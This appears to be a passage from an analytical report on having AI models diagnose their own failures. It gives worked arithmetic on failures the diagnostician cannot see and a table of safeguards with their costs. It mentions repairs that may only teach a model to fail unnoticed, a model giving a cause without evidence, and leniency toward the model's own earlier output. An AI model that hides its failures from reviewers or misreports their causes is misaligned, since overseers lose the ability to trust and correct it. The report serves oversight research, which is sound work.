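| 3 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 67% |

In general, if V failures are visible at the start, U are invisible and each round fixes a fraction f of the visible ones, then after n rounds:

invisible share = U / (U + V·(1 − f)ⁿ)

The developer sees the count fall from 80 to 10, a reduction of 87.5%, while the true reduction is 70%. The model is much better, but the diagnostician can't find most of its remaining failures. A fourth round would halve the measured count again, to 5, but lower the true total only from 30 to 25.

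These numbers are illustrative, and real repairs could do better or worse. A good fix may also remove invisible failures that have the same cause. If each round removed a quarter of the invisible failures, about 8 would remain after three rounds, for a total of about 18 failures. But some fixes may only teach the model to fail in a way the diagnostician doesn't notice. If one in five apparent fixes did this, 34 invisible failures would remain, for a total of 44. The developer couldn't tell the two cases apart, because the measured count would be 10 in both.

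Chen and colleagues raise a similar problem. Some failures have no benchmark because they are new or because they were too minor in weaker models to justify one, so automated researchers have no score to improve.

### Safeguards and what they cost

| Safeguard | What it mainly prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Review in a fresh context | Leniency towards the model's own previous turn | Another model call |
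| Reviewer from another developer | Mistakes peculiar to one model | Fees, and sharing confidential records |
| Replay or counterfactual test | Acceptance of a plausible but wrong cause | About $2 per investigation in CHIVE, plus running the target |
| Failures with known causes | Overconfidence in the diagnostician | Collecting and renewing them |
| "Unknown cause" verdict | Training on a guess | Some failures stay unrepaired |
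| Human check of a random sample | Reliance on what models can recognize | Researchers' time, at $150 an hour in Chen and colleagues' study |

Replay has the strongest evidence, because rerunning the task can show that a diagnosis is wrong, whichever model proposed it. However, many replays are inconclusive, as DoVer's often were, and editing the prompt cannot test whether the cause lies in the training data.

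A fresh context is so easy to set up that there is hardly a reason not to use one. It helped GPT-5 judge its own patches, but Song's mixed results suggest that the benefit may often be small. In the worked example, a fresh context would reveal only the invisible failures that the model could have recognized in someone else's work.

A reviewer from another developer can reduce the number of invisible failures. If the second model also misses 20 of the 100, both models would miss the same 4 if their errors were independent, but about 9 with an error correlation of 0.3, according to the false-agreement formula. If the developer repairs whatever either model finds, about 20 failures remain after three rounds instead of 30. The measured count would be 11 instead of 10, so the pipeline with two reviewers would look slightly worse even though it produced a better model. This assumes that the second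 model is about as accurate as the first. A much weaker one would add less, and its false alarms would take time to check.

A developer can measure how often the diagnostician is right by testing it on failures whose causes are already known. Failures that arose naturally are better for this than deliberately inserted ones, which can be easy to spot.

A good test set can become misleading as repairs continue. Suppose the diagnostician finds 40 of the 50 known failures in the test set. At that rate, the 80 failures it finds at the start of the worked example imply a total of 100, which is correct. After three rounds of repairs, it may still find 40 of the 50, and the 10 other failures it finds would then imply a total of 12.5, although 30 remain. The repairs have removed the failures that it finds easily, while the test set still has its original mix. The developer therefore has to keep adding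 failures to the test set that earlier rounds missed, such as ones that users reported.

The reason to allow an "unknown cause" verdict is that models readily name a cause without good evidence, as Claude Opus 4.8 did when it blamed the user's opinion every time. The verdict keeps the problem open, whereas a wrong cause can lead to harmful training and make the problem look solved. The verdict helps only if the model uses it when it should, and CARE's results don't show whether it does. Developers also need to follow up these cases, which may include the failures that the diagnostician understands least.

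Human checks are the only safeguard in the table that doesn't depend on some model recognizing the failure or on someone having a cause to test. They are expensive when failures are rare. If the 20 invisible failures were spread over 10,000 runs, a person would have to read about 1,500 randomly chosen runs to have a 95% chance of reading at least one that failed. At ten minutes a run and $150 an hour, that would cost $37,500, and the person might still not notice the failure. If failures affected 5% of runs, about 60 runs would give the same chance, for $1,500.

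A developer should learn more for the money by checking a small sample of accepted diagnoses than by looking for missed failures, because wrong diagnoses are probably much more common. If a third were wrong, a sample of 20 would contain six or seven of them. Reviewers would need the replay results as well as the transcript, or they might accept the same plausible explanation as the model. When METR used AI analysts, three people could check only part of their work, which suggests setting aside time for review before an investigation begins.

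OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its guidelines for that documentation include investigations of misalignment incidents, so a wrong diagnosis could soon help to justify further training.

### The case for keeping self-diagnosis

Self-diagnosis is the easiest way to get a possible cause of a failure, because the failed model already has the conversation in its context and asking for an explanation takes one more message. If the developer is going to test the answer anyway, a wrong one wastes only that test.

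A model's own explanation may also provide information that other sources don't. After special training, Qwen3.6-27B recognized its own misbehaviour somewhat better than an outside model that read the same transcripts. Anthropic has developed introspection adapters, which train a model to report behaviours it learned during fine-tuning, and found that the technique works on models with very different fine-tuning. The technique could help identify causes in the training data, which transcripts don't contain.

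An outside reviewer isn't always better. Keeta could use a stronger model to diagnose CARE-31B, but a company with one of the most capable models may find only weaker ones elsewhere. A reviewer's accuracy tends to matter more than its model family. The company may also be unable to send private conversations, training data or details of an unreleased model to a competitor. Even when it can, the other model may refuse, as Hugging Face found.

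These advantages are greatest when the model only suggests causes and fixes, and they don't justify letting it approve its own suggestions. Jiang and colleagues propose a similar division for CARE, in which CARE-31B writes its own corrections but others do the inspection, diagnosis and verification.
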